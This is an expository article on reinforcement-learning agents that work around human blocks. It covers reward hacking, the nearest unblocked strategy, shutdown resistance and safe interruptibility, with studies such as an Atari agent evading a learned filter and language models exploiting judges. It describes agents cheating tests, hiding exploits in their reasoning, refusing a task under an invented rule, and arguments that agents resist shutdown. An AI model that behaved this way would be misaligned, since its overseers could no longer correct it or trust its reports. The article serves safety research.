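# How reinforcement-learning agents respond when humans try to stop them: models and evidence

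## Why an agent trained on reward might work around a block

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. They can seldom specify a reward that matches what they want in every case, so agents often earn it in ways nobody intended. People then forbid the behaviour, penalise it, take over the controls or switch the agent off. According to an argument that dates back to at least 2008, these measures will often fail because a capable agent will take the best remaining route to reward, which may involve evading the people trying to stop it.

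The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

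Suppose a robot that delivers post in an office building receives a reward of 10 on delivery and nothing before that. Three routes lead to the post room: through a laboratory (three steps), through the laboratory's storeroom (four steps) and along the corridor (eight steps). The staff would like the robot to use the corridor because it knocks over glassware on the other two routes, but the reward includes no penalty for this. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the laboratory route returns 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, the storeroom 7.29 and the corridor 4.78. For a more far-sighted robot, with γ = 0.99, the gaps are much smaller (9.80, 9.70 and 9.32) but the order is the same. Successful training will therefore produce a policy that goes through the laboratory.

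### What a block changes in the model

Counter-effort here means anything people do to stop or change what an agent does. Each kind of counter-effort alters a different part of the MDP.

- Removing an action. The staff lock the laboratory door, and the move through it disappears from the list of actions. The best remaining route is the storeroom, at 7.29.
- Adding a penalty. The designers subtract some amount p from the reward when the robot enters the laboratory. If that is its first step, the route is now worth 8.1 − p. A penalty of 2 sends the robot to the storeroom. A penalty of 0.5 leaves the laboratory on top at 7.6, so the robot goes on using it and pays.
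- Replacing an action. A supervisor watches, and whenever the robot picks the laboratory, the supervisor steers it into the corridor. The action is still available but leads somewhere else, which means that the transition probabilities have changed.
- Ending the episode (one run of the task). Somebody switches the robot off on seeing it in the laboratory, and it loses all later reward. If this happens with probability q, the route is worth 8.1 × (1 − q). A 5 per cent risk leaves it the best route, at about 7.7, while a 30 per cent risk brings it down to 5.67.

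A written instruction is weaker than any of these because it changes what a language model reads but not its available actions or its reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four language models on coding tasks under prompts that ranged from requesting the exploitation of flawed tests to prohibiting it. The prohibitions delayed the exploitation and made it rarer but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised it. The prompts also described the three available exploits, so the models were informed of them even when prohibited from using them.

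Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, meaning that an agent obtains reward by an effective but unintended route. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two sources of it, a flawed reward and a gap in the environment. Designers have to fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by closing the gap. The two sources overlap in the case of the post robot. Locking a door closes one gap, but the reward still doesn't penalise breaking glass, so the robot can use the next door along.

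### The nearest unblocked strategy

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent settles on a strategy because that strategy scores highest on its objective.
2. People dislike the strategy and ban it. The ban covers that strategy and leaves the rest of the objective as it was.
3. The agent moves to the highest-scoring strategy that the ban does not cover.
4. Close neighbours of the banned strategy usually share whatever made it score well, so the replacement may be nearly the same thing and do the same harm.
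5. If the agent can also affect the people who impose the bans, for instance by hiding from them or disabling a switch, those strategies compete on the same terms as the rest.

The name "nearest unblocked strategy" comes from an Arbital article of that title on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend). Its main example is an AI with the goal of human happiness. At first the AI organises files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin, and its programmers subtract 100 units of utility for that. It moves on to cocaine. They extend the penalty to the other known drugs, and it starts planning research into a new one. In later rounds it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each patch works until the AI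 becomes more capable and has more options. The new best option is then the one that makes the smallest change needed to escape the patch.

The article makes this prediction only under three conditions. First, the agent must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar option for the same reason it found the first. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that it has too many neighbouring options for anyone to describe them all correctly. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition. A designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre square can check the whole game and confirm that no other square plays the same role, so the ban is complete. Chess is too large to check this way, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a chess program has an exact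 definition of a win and nobody needs an endless series of patches to tell it which positions are good.

The post robot is closer to tic-tac-toe. It has three routes, so two locks are enough to keep it from working around a block. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether real systems resemble the robot or the happiness machine, which has to be established case by case.

Paul, a commenter on the article, accepted its reasoning but thought that a system that maximises something "except in these bad ways" was doomed from the start, so he expected reasonable people to explore other designs. Developers do patch such systems, however. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. The developers cleaned up leftover files, restricted access and set a "hack agent" to look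 for remaining leaks. They repeated this cycle until the hack agent could find no exploit in any of the environments. A more capable agent might still find a leak that the hack agent missed, just as the happiness machine finds another one each time it gains more options.

### How complete a ban has to be

Blocking most unwanted strategies may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty unwanted strategies each score above the one the designers intended, and that the designers block each of them, independently, with probability 0.95. The probability that they block all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In the other 64 per cent of cases, at least one remains available, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring option will use an unwanted strategy. To have a 95 per cent chance of blocking all twenty, the designers would have to block each one with probability of about 0.997.

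This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the agent finds every strategy the designers missed. If it finds each one only half the time, the chance that it ends up doing what the designers intended rises from 0.36 to about 0.60, so a less capable agent is safer in this model. The second is that the designers' chance of blocking one strategy is independent of whether they block the others. If a single good rule covers all twenty strategies instead, the designers succeed with probability 0.95.

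Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could learn a general rule from a series of specific bans. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. The robot could learn what these bans have in common and conclude that it should leave all vases alone. It has to generalise to some extent anyway, because even the ban on breaking white vases must hold in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that a sufficiently varied set of bans might let a system infer restrictions nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children. He was unsure that this would work, since the system might learn to manipulate the human instead. A learner that favours simple explanations can also choose the wrong one. When a person gives reward by pressing a button, "reward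 comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the data than any account of what the person wanted.

An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives this reply some support. Researchers took a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that had learned to cheat on a programming task, and subtracted a fixed penalty from its reward during training whenever they detected a cheat. As they raised the penalty, the model also cheated less on problems outside the training task. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the cheating rate dropped from 38 to 15 per cent. On another standard set, LeetCodeDataset, it dropped from 14 to 3 per cent. However, about two fifths of the cheating on HumanEval remained, and the method requires a detector that recognises cheating.

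### A theorem about proxy rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much designers would have to specify in advance for a very capable agent to be safe. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward and gives the agent a proxy reward that carries some information about the true one. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

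They measure catastrophe against two baselines. The higher one is the best average true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot under the control of an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The lower baseline is the average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with the true one. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary end. They place a safety threshold v between the two baselines and count anything below it as catastrophic. For the agent to stay at or above v on average, the information I that the proxy carries about the true reward, in bits, must satisfy

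I ≥ (1/a) × D(v ‖ s), where D(v ‖ s) = v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)).

Here s is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart v and s are, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability, a, is the highest of these chances. The factor 1/a enters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/a fallbacks before the agent can expect to reach one.

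The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and s is the share of safe outcomes. If that share is one in a hundred, the threshold is 0.5 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is about 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which no designer would find prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme values in mind. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, an outcome is an entire future of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the fallbacks might number in the millions or billions. These are rough guesses for illustration, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

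The proof also needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that these rewards are independent of what the agent can reach. The proof therefore excludes the kind of learning that Armstrong hoped for. A second theorem allows some of this learning. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups and that the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a group instead of that of a single outcome. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, the multiplier does not shrink at all. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation, including generalisation between groups, to future work.

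Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation with which the agent does better than the harmless, ignorant policy, provided that some of the best ignorant policies can turn out better than others. The limit is a penalty for deviating from those policies. The theorem does not specify how large the penalty should be.

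This result assumes that the designer fixes the reward once, before the agent learns its environment. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after seeing it, and they name continual correction of the reward as one possible solution. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a finished list of bans than against relying on people who keep watching and correcting. The model doesn't include anyone trying to stop the agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent would let them.

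### Found by training or planned by the agent

In the numbered argument, the agent "moves to" the next-best strategy, which can happen in two ways. Training can find a workaround by trial and error. The agent varies its behaviour, some variant gets past the block and earns reward, and training makes that variant more frequent. The agent doesn't need to know that people exist or that they meant to forbid anything. Alternatively, the agent can plan a workaround by predicting what people will do and choosing its action based on that prediction. Training can only reinforce what an agent has already tried, so a workaround found by training comes after a series of attempts, while a planned one may appear the first time the agent is blocked.

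There is direct evidence that agents find workarounds. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known holes: a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early, or change the configuration of the testing tool. At about step 180, when the cheating rate was 40 per cent, they copied the model and continued training each copy under a different reward, without telling the model about the change. In three copies, they closed two of the holes and left one open. Sixty steps later, the rates of cheating through the open hole were 61, 54 and 49 per cent, and this accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all cheating in each copy. In the original run, with no holes closed, total cheating levelled off near 65 per cent, so closing two of the three holes did little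 to reduce cheating.

Changing the reward worked far better. When Beigi and colleagues switched another copy of the model to a complete set of tests, cheating dropped from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within twenty steps and later to 3 per cent. But the model retained what it had learned. When they brought the flawed tests back, cheating returned to a sustained 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

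In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write high-scoring plans in simulated regulatory settings, such as airline ticketing and pharmaceutical patents. After each round, software turned every successful loophole into a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch received no reward. They continued this for 100 rounds in five settings. The model reached its best scores early but kept finding new loopholes to the end, and some later plans used an old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patch against it. Larger penalties mostly delayed the first successful loophole.

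The study also tested a copy of the model that saw its own growing list of patches but whose weights stayed fixed. This copy rediscovered 43 per cent of the loopholes that real regulators had once closed, compared with 61 per cent for the trained model. The model could therefore find many of the loopholes without further training, though training helped it find more. Many of the patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not how it worked, so better-aimed patches might have ended the series sooner. A language model also stood in for society and scored the plans. Given these limits, Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence for a mechanism and do not estimate real-world damage.

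The line between finding a workaround by trial and error and planning one is not perfectly sharp. In the coding experiment, the model, when asked directly, reasoned about the remaining hole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that hole more. Trial and error had evidently given it some knowledge of the checker that it could apply. But that knowledge concerned a test program. To show that an agent planned around people, an experimenter would have to hold the reward fixed, vary what the agent can know about their intentions, and see whether its behaviour changes.

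### The claim that agents will resist interference

The stronger prediction, that an agent will resist being stopped whatever its task, is a claim about planning. The usual source is *The basic AI drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves from harm and protect their utility functions, the measures of what they aim at, from modification. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it will give a very low score to actions that allow this and try to prevent them. He also argued that a system with a reason to rewrite its own code would treat restrictions on access as "problems to solve", and that if its designers gave it an aversion to rewriting itself, it might build other agents to run the changed code. In *The Basic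 AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case to the chess robot alone and complained that very intelligent people still disputed it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that a few instrumental goals, pursued because they help with another goal, are useful for nearly any final goal. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives and keeps the same goal. Bostrom added that such an agent would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goals, and that human beings might be among those threats. He also cautioned that an agent need not value its survival for its own sake, that software able to copy itself has little reason to protect any one machine, and that we can't tell which action an agent will take just from knowing it has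 a convergent reason.

The discount factor determines how much an agent can gain by preventing shutdown. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, indefinitely, has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It would lose that return if it were permanently shut down, so it would do better to prevent shutdown if that meant giving up less reward. This applies only if some action prevents shutdown and the agent's predictions cover both that action and the switch. The incentive vanishes as γ approaches zero, because the agent gives less and less weight to later reward.

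Philosophers have asked how general the tendency is, and later work has turned part of the claim into theorems about the power an agent can gain. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, towards preserving their present desires. These biases fall well short of making it certain that any given agent will resist being switched off.

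*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its designers defined, so no amount of computing power would lead it to tactics in the outside world. This is right for a program whose states are board positions and whose actions are legal moves, because its MDP does not include the plug. But Omohundro's robot acts in the physical world and predicts what happens there, and the post itself later raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space. Even an agent that can reach the switch cannot learn about it by trial and error unless training includes some interruptions. Without them, resistance would have to come from planning or from habits that the agent learned on other obstacles.

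## An Atari agent and the filter that was meant to stop it

An agent can learn to get around a block by trial and error only if it meets the block during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in which an agent did meet one. A human blocked the agent's worst actions while it learned to play Atari video games, and a classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over the blocking. The aim was to train an agent without a single catastrophe, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't do because the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from it.

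### How the filter worked

At each step the agent proposed an action, and the human, watching a slowed-down game, either allowed it or substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each substitution. The researchers recorded every frame, the proposed action and the human's decision. After about 4.5 hours, they used these records to train an image classifier, the "Blocker", to predict what the human would have blocked. They tuned it to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it sometimes blocked a harmless action. The Blocker then took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

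Nobody minds what happens to a player in an Atari game, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game to be a catastrophe.

- In Pong, the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in normal play.
- In Space Invaders, the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player loses a life on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

An overseer can prevent all three types of catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well.

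### Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent could earn more points by dying on Level 1, the catastrophe the Blocker was meant to prevent. If the player dies at the right moment, the game sends it back to repeat part of Level 1. Agents score more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents discovered this "Score Exploit", and a perfect Blocker would have ended it by preventing every death on Level 1.

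With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still stopping the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the upper edge of the screen to the right-hand corner, then stayed there until the Coyote killed it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier failed to catch this because the position looks so different from the others. In preliminary experiments, an agent had found other gaps in a still earlier version.

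The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained it. The average death rate was 0.005 per frame without oversight, 0.002 with the failed Blocker and 0.0001 with the corrected one, which still let through about one death in every 10,000 frames. The 0.002 average is well below the rate at the end of the failed Blocker's run, presumably because it includes the safe early period.

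The repair took little effort, which suggests that the failure came at least partly from careless labelling rather than from a limit on what the classifier could learn. But the researchers looked for the mistakes only after the agent had got past the filter. If they had stopped the run at 15 million frames, they would probably have reported a success.

### Why the Pong filter held

In a harder test, Saunders and colleagues applied the Pong Blocker to agents other than the one it had learned from. These included some with different networks, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents could still master the game.

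The forbidden region in Pong is simple because it depends only on the paddle's height, which is visible in the picture, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for the classifier to learn the rule. There is no unusual way for the paddle to be too low, so the agent can't do the same harm through a slightly different behaviour that the ban misses. In Road Runner, the player can die in many places, and the classifier has to recognise the danger in each.

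The agent also had more to gain in Road Runner, where dying earned extra points, than in Pong, where entering the forbidden zone earned nothing. The Pong agent previously rewarded for entering the zone is only a partial check on this difference. It began with a habit of entering the zone, but the paper doesn't report that it still gained anything by getting past the filter. A stricter test would have kept rewarding it for entering the zone.

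Blocking also had to continue indefinitely. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in an episode. Once the Pong agent rarely tried the forbidden action, further training made it forget what it had learned about that action, and the probability of trying it again varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped trying entirely only when the researchers froze its network and removed the randomness from its choices.

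### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a human must watch to produce enough training data for a Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a human takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe observed, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of a little over four hours. Building a filter takes much more human time when the agent seldom attempts a catastrophe. After the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

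The formula also leaves out catastrophes that the agent attempts only after the human has stopped watching. In Road Runner, the human's records covered 20,000 frames, but the agent found its second exploit after 16 million. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a person would have had to watch for about 148 days without a break to see it.

The researchers proposed calling the human back whenever the agent reached unfamiliar states and using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is watching. Work on learned filters has continued in robotics, where *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, with human takeover as a fallback.

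### An adversary with no model of its opponent

Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner agent "adversarial" and describe it as performing a "random search for adversarial examples". In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that makes a classifier err, and the term needn't imply intention. The agent was model-free, meaning that it learned which actions tended to lead to points without learning to predict how the game would respond. Nothing in its design represented the Blocker or the human whose decisions the Blocker copied. If a bug in the game had blocked the same actions, the agent could have learned the same route to the corner.

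Training thus led the agent to a new way of dying that worked around the Blocker. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that keeping whatever scores highly can be enough to concentrate behaviour on an evaluator's weakness. Some algorithms can ignore overrides when learning, but this agent lost reward each time it was overridden, so training steered it away from the deaths that the Blocker recognised, while other deaths still increased its reward.

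The experiment is therefore good evidence for the first four steps of the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. The agent moved the banned strategy to a different part of the screen, where it did the same harm. The experiment provides no evidence for the fifth step, in which an agent acts on the people who impose the bans. The agent also did most of the adapting. The Blocker stayed fixed while the agent trained, and the humans' only reported response to the failure was one round of corrections.

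### Learned judges since 2025

Developers still train agents against learned substitutes for human judgement. The agent is now usually a language model, and the substitute is often a second language model, called a judge, that grades the agent's answers and supplies the reward. An agent can exploit wrong answers that the judge accepts, as the Road Runner agent exploited the top right corner. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which answers collapsed into short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, because the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers responded much as Saunders and colleagues had, by retraining judges on a corrected and enlarged set of examples.

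Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether it is possible to predict which of a judge's mistakes a model will exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward, while a hidden checker recorded whether the answers were right. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone bracket and a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they calculated the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying the rate at which the model produces it, the rate at which the judge accepts it, and the 256 answers in each training step. If the model produces a pattern 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the pattern earns about six rewards per step. If the model produces a pattern only 0.3 per cent of the time, it earns 0.7 rewards per step even when the judge accepts it 90 per cent of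 the time.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six. Lyu and colleagues also repeated two of these runs with a rule banning the pattern that had taken hold first. Exploitation began 10 and 20 training steps later, with a different pattern.

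The same arithmetic may explain why the Road Runner exploit took 16 million frames. An agent that rarely wanders into the corner rarely collects the reward for dying there, so a lack of exploitation early in training is weak evidence that the filter has no hole. However, the model in the study almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The study covers one small model over 300 training steps, and is a better guide to which loophole comes first than to how often models find one unaided.

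How often a judge errs also matters less than whether the agent can cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause it to stall or collapse. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards on 40 per cent of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from about 76 to 72 per cent. In another, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. A filter that misses occasional deaths at random is therefore less dangerous than one that always misses deaths in the same corner.

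Models exploit stronger judges less. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers, then had three stronger models check each criterion that the training judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar difference on school mathematics. With a small judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 68 to 100 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 9 per cent. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy ended where it began.

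*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Among judges that graded without reasoning first, using a larger one only delayed the exploitation. Models trained with judges that did reason first also scored well with a stronger judge reserved for evaluation. One of these models had learned to refuse the task, cite an invented rule against it and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Its rapid gains began only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so this exploit, too, was discovered late. Even after the researchers rewrote the evaluating judge's instructions to target the trick, the judge did not detect it.

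### How far anecdotes can carry the pattern

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented and told first-hand, from the work of more than 100 researchers. In several, an agent got past whatever was judging it. In one, humans judged from video clips whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In another, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations and wait until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the reward function counted as success.

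The collection's cases come from simulated games, a real fusion reactor, evolved circuits and language models, so it is hard to blame the pattern on one algorithm or one laboratory. The editors also mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. But the researchers reported these cases because they were surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing similar happened. The collection therefore can't show how common workarounds are or whether they become more common as agents improve.

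The paper also describes fixes that apparently worked. A controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine. Engineers removed those coils from its available actions, and the retrained controller kept the plasma stable without them. Such cases are some evidence against the paper's expectation of an "arms race" between alignment techniques and ways around them.

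The order of events can be uncertain too. According to the paper, after researchers patched an exploit in StarCraft, the agents learned to leave the area where they were in control, so that the game's own program fought for them. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, says this happened in the first experiments without the extra rewards that had led to the earlier exploit, so it is unclear whether the patch had anything to do with it.

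## When a supervisor overrides the agent's actions

Agents that learn by trial and error only sometimes learn to avoid overrides. The Atari agent learned to get past its filter, but it was also penalized whenever the filter replaced one of its actions. When a supervisor replaces actions without a penalty, the result depends on the learning algorithm, and one of the best-known algorithms ends up with the same policy as if nobody had intervened.

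Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, introduce the problem with a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 per step for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives nothing. This lowers the average reward for outside work to at most 0.5 per step, so the robot does better by staying inside. The designers' interventions have taught it to prefer the less important job, even though they gave it the right reward. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable the button that stops it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

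### Safe interruptibility

Their idea was to apply the interruption to the agent's policy and leave its environment alone. Normally the agent follows its own policy, π. During an interruption it follows another one, π^INT, which might tell it to stand still or step back from a cliff. The policy that it actually follows in state s is therefore a mixture:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π^INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

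I(s) lies between 0 and 1 and marks the states where an interruption should start, for instance because an operator has sent a signal. θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π^INT, some schedule of θ that rises towards 1 lets the value of π approach that of the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. In the strong version, the gap between these values goes to zero, while in the weak version only its average over time does. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues put it more simply: after enough training, the expected value of the learned policy is the same whether or not interruptions occurred.

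People can keep stopping an agent that meets the definition without teaching it anything about being stopped. The definition is about learning, so such an agent can still have an unsafe policy.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s. After the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves the entry towards a new estimate by a fraction α of the difference, where α is the learning rate.

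Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in how they value the new state. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions available there, even if the agent then takes a different action. Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the agent takes next. If a supervisor overrides that action, Sarsa's estimate changes and Q-learning's does not.

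Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa fails with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to the second. In the second state, it can earn 1 again unless the supervisor forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without overrides, the best policy earns 1 at every step and returns 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, compared with 1.8 for staying in the first state. If overrides happen at least half the time, that policy returns 1.75 or less, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted. Q-learning still values the second state at 2, the return from the best action there, so it keeps entering that state even though the overrides reduce its reward.

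Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, like Q-learning. When the supervisor overrides the agent, the update uses a next action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. They call this version Safe Sarsa.

### What the proof requires

The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, with bounded rewards. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while becoming less and less random.

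If interruptions always took effect in some state, the agent could never explore its other actions there, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to stay below 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the button fails one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred at the ten-thousandth, which would make it a poor emergency stop. A smaller c makes failures rarer, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

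Orseau and Armstrong also answer the claim by Omohundro and Bostrom that a very intelligent agent would resist shutdown. Their counterexample is an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. It acts on the first hypothesis in a long list that fits its experience so far, with bursts of random exploration. They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, so an agent can learn very well and still be indifferent to interruption. But this one is indifferent only because it plans as though it will never be interrupted again. They also prove that the policy that earns the most reward given the interruptions is not safely interruptible in general. Their counterexample therefore does not refute the claim for agents that do count future interruptions.

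The guarantee also doesn't extend to several agents that learn side by side. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty for doing so reduces its reward less than the delays would. Adam still has full control of his car but is afraid to use it, so the human has adapted to the agent. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't prevent this, because Adam's interruptions are part of the environment from which Bob's car learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if the agents can detect interruptions and delete the affected experiences before learning from them.

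### Indifference methods

Safe interruptibility is one of a class of proposals called indifference methods. According to *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), these methods achieve a control feature, such as an off switch, indirectly by making the agent indifferent to something in its environment. They need only a simple change to the reward, which designers can make without understanding everything the reward implies. In theory, the agent would stay indifferent even if it became far more capable than its controllers.

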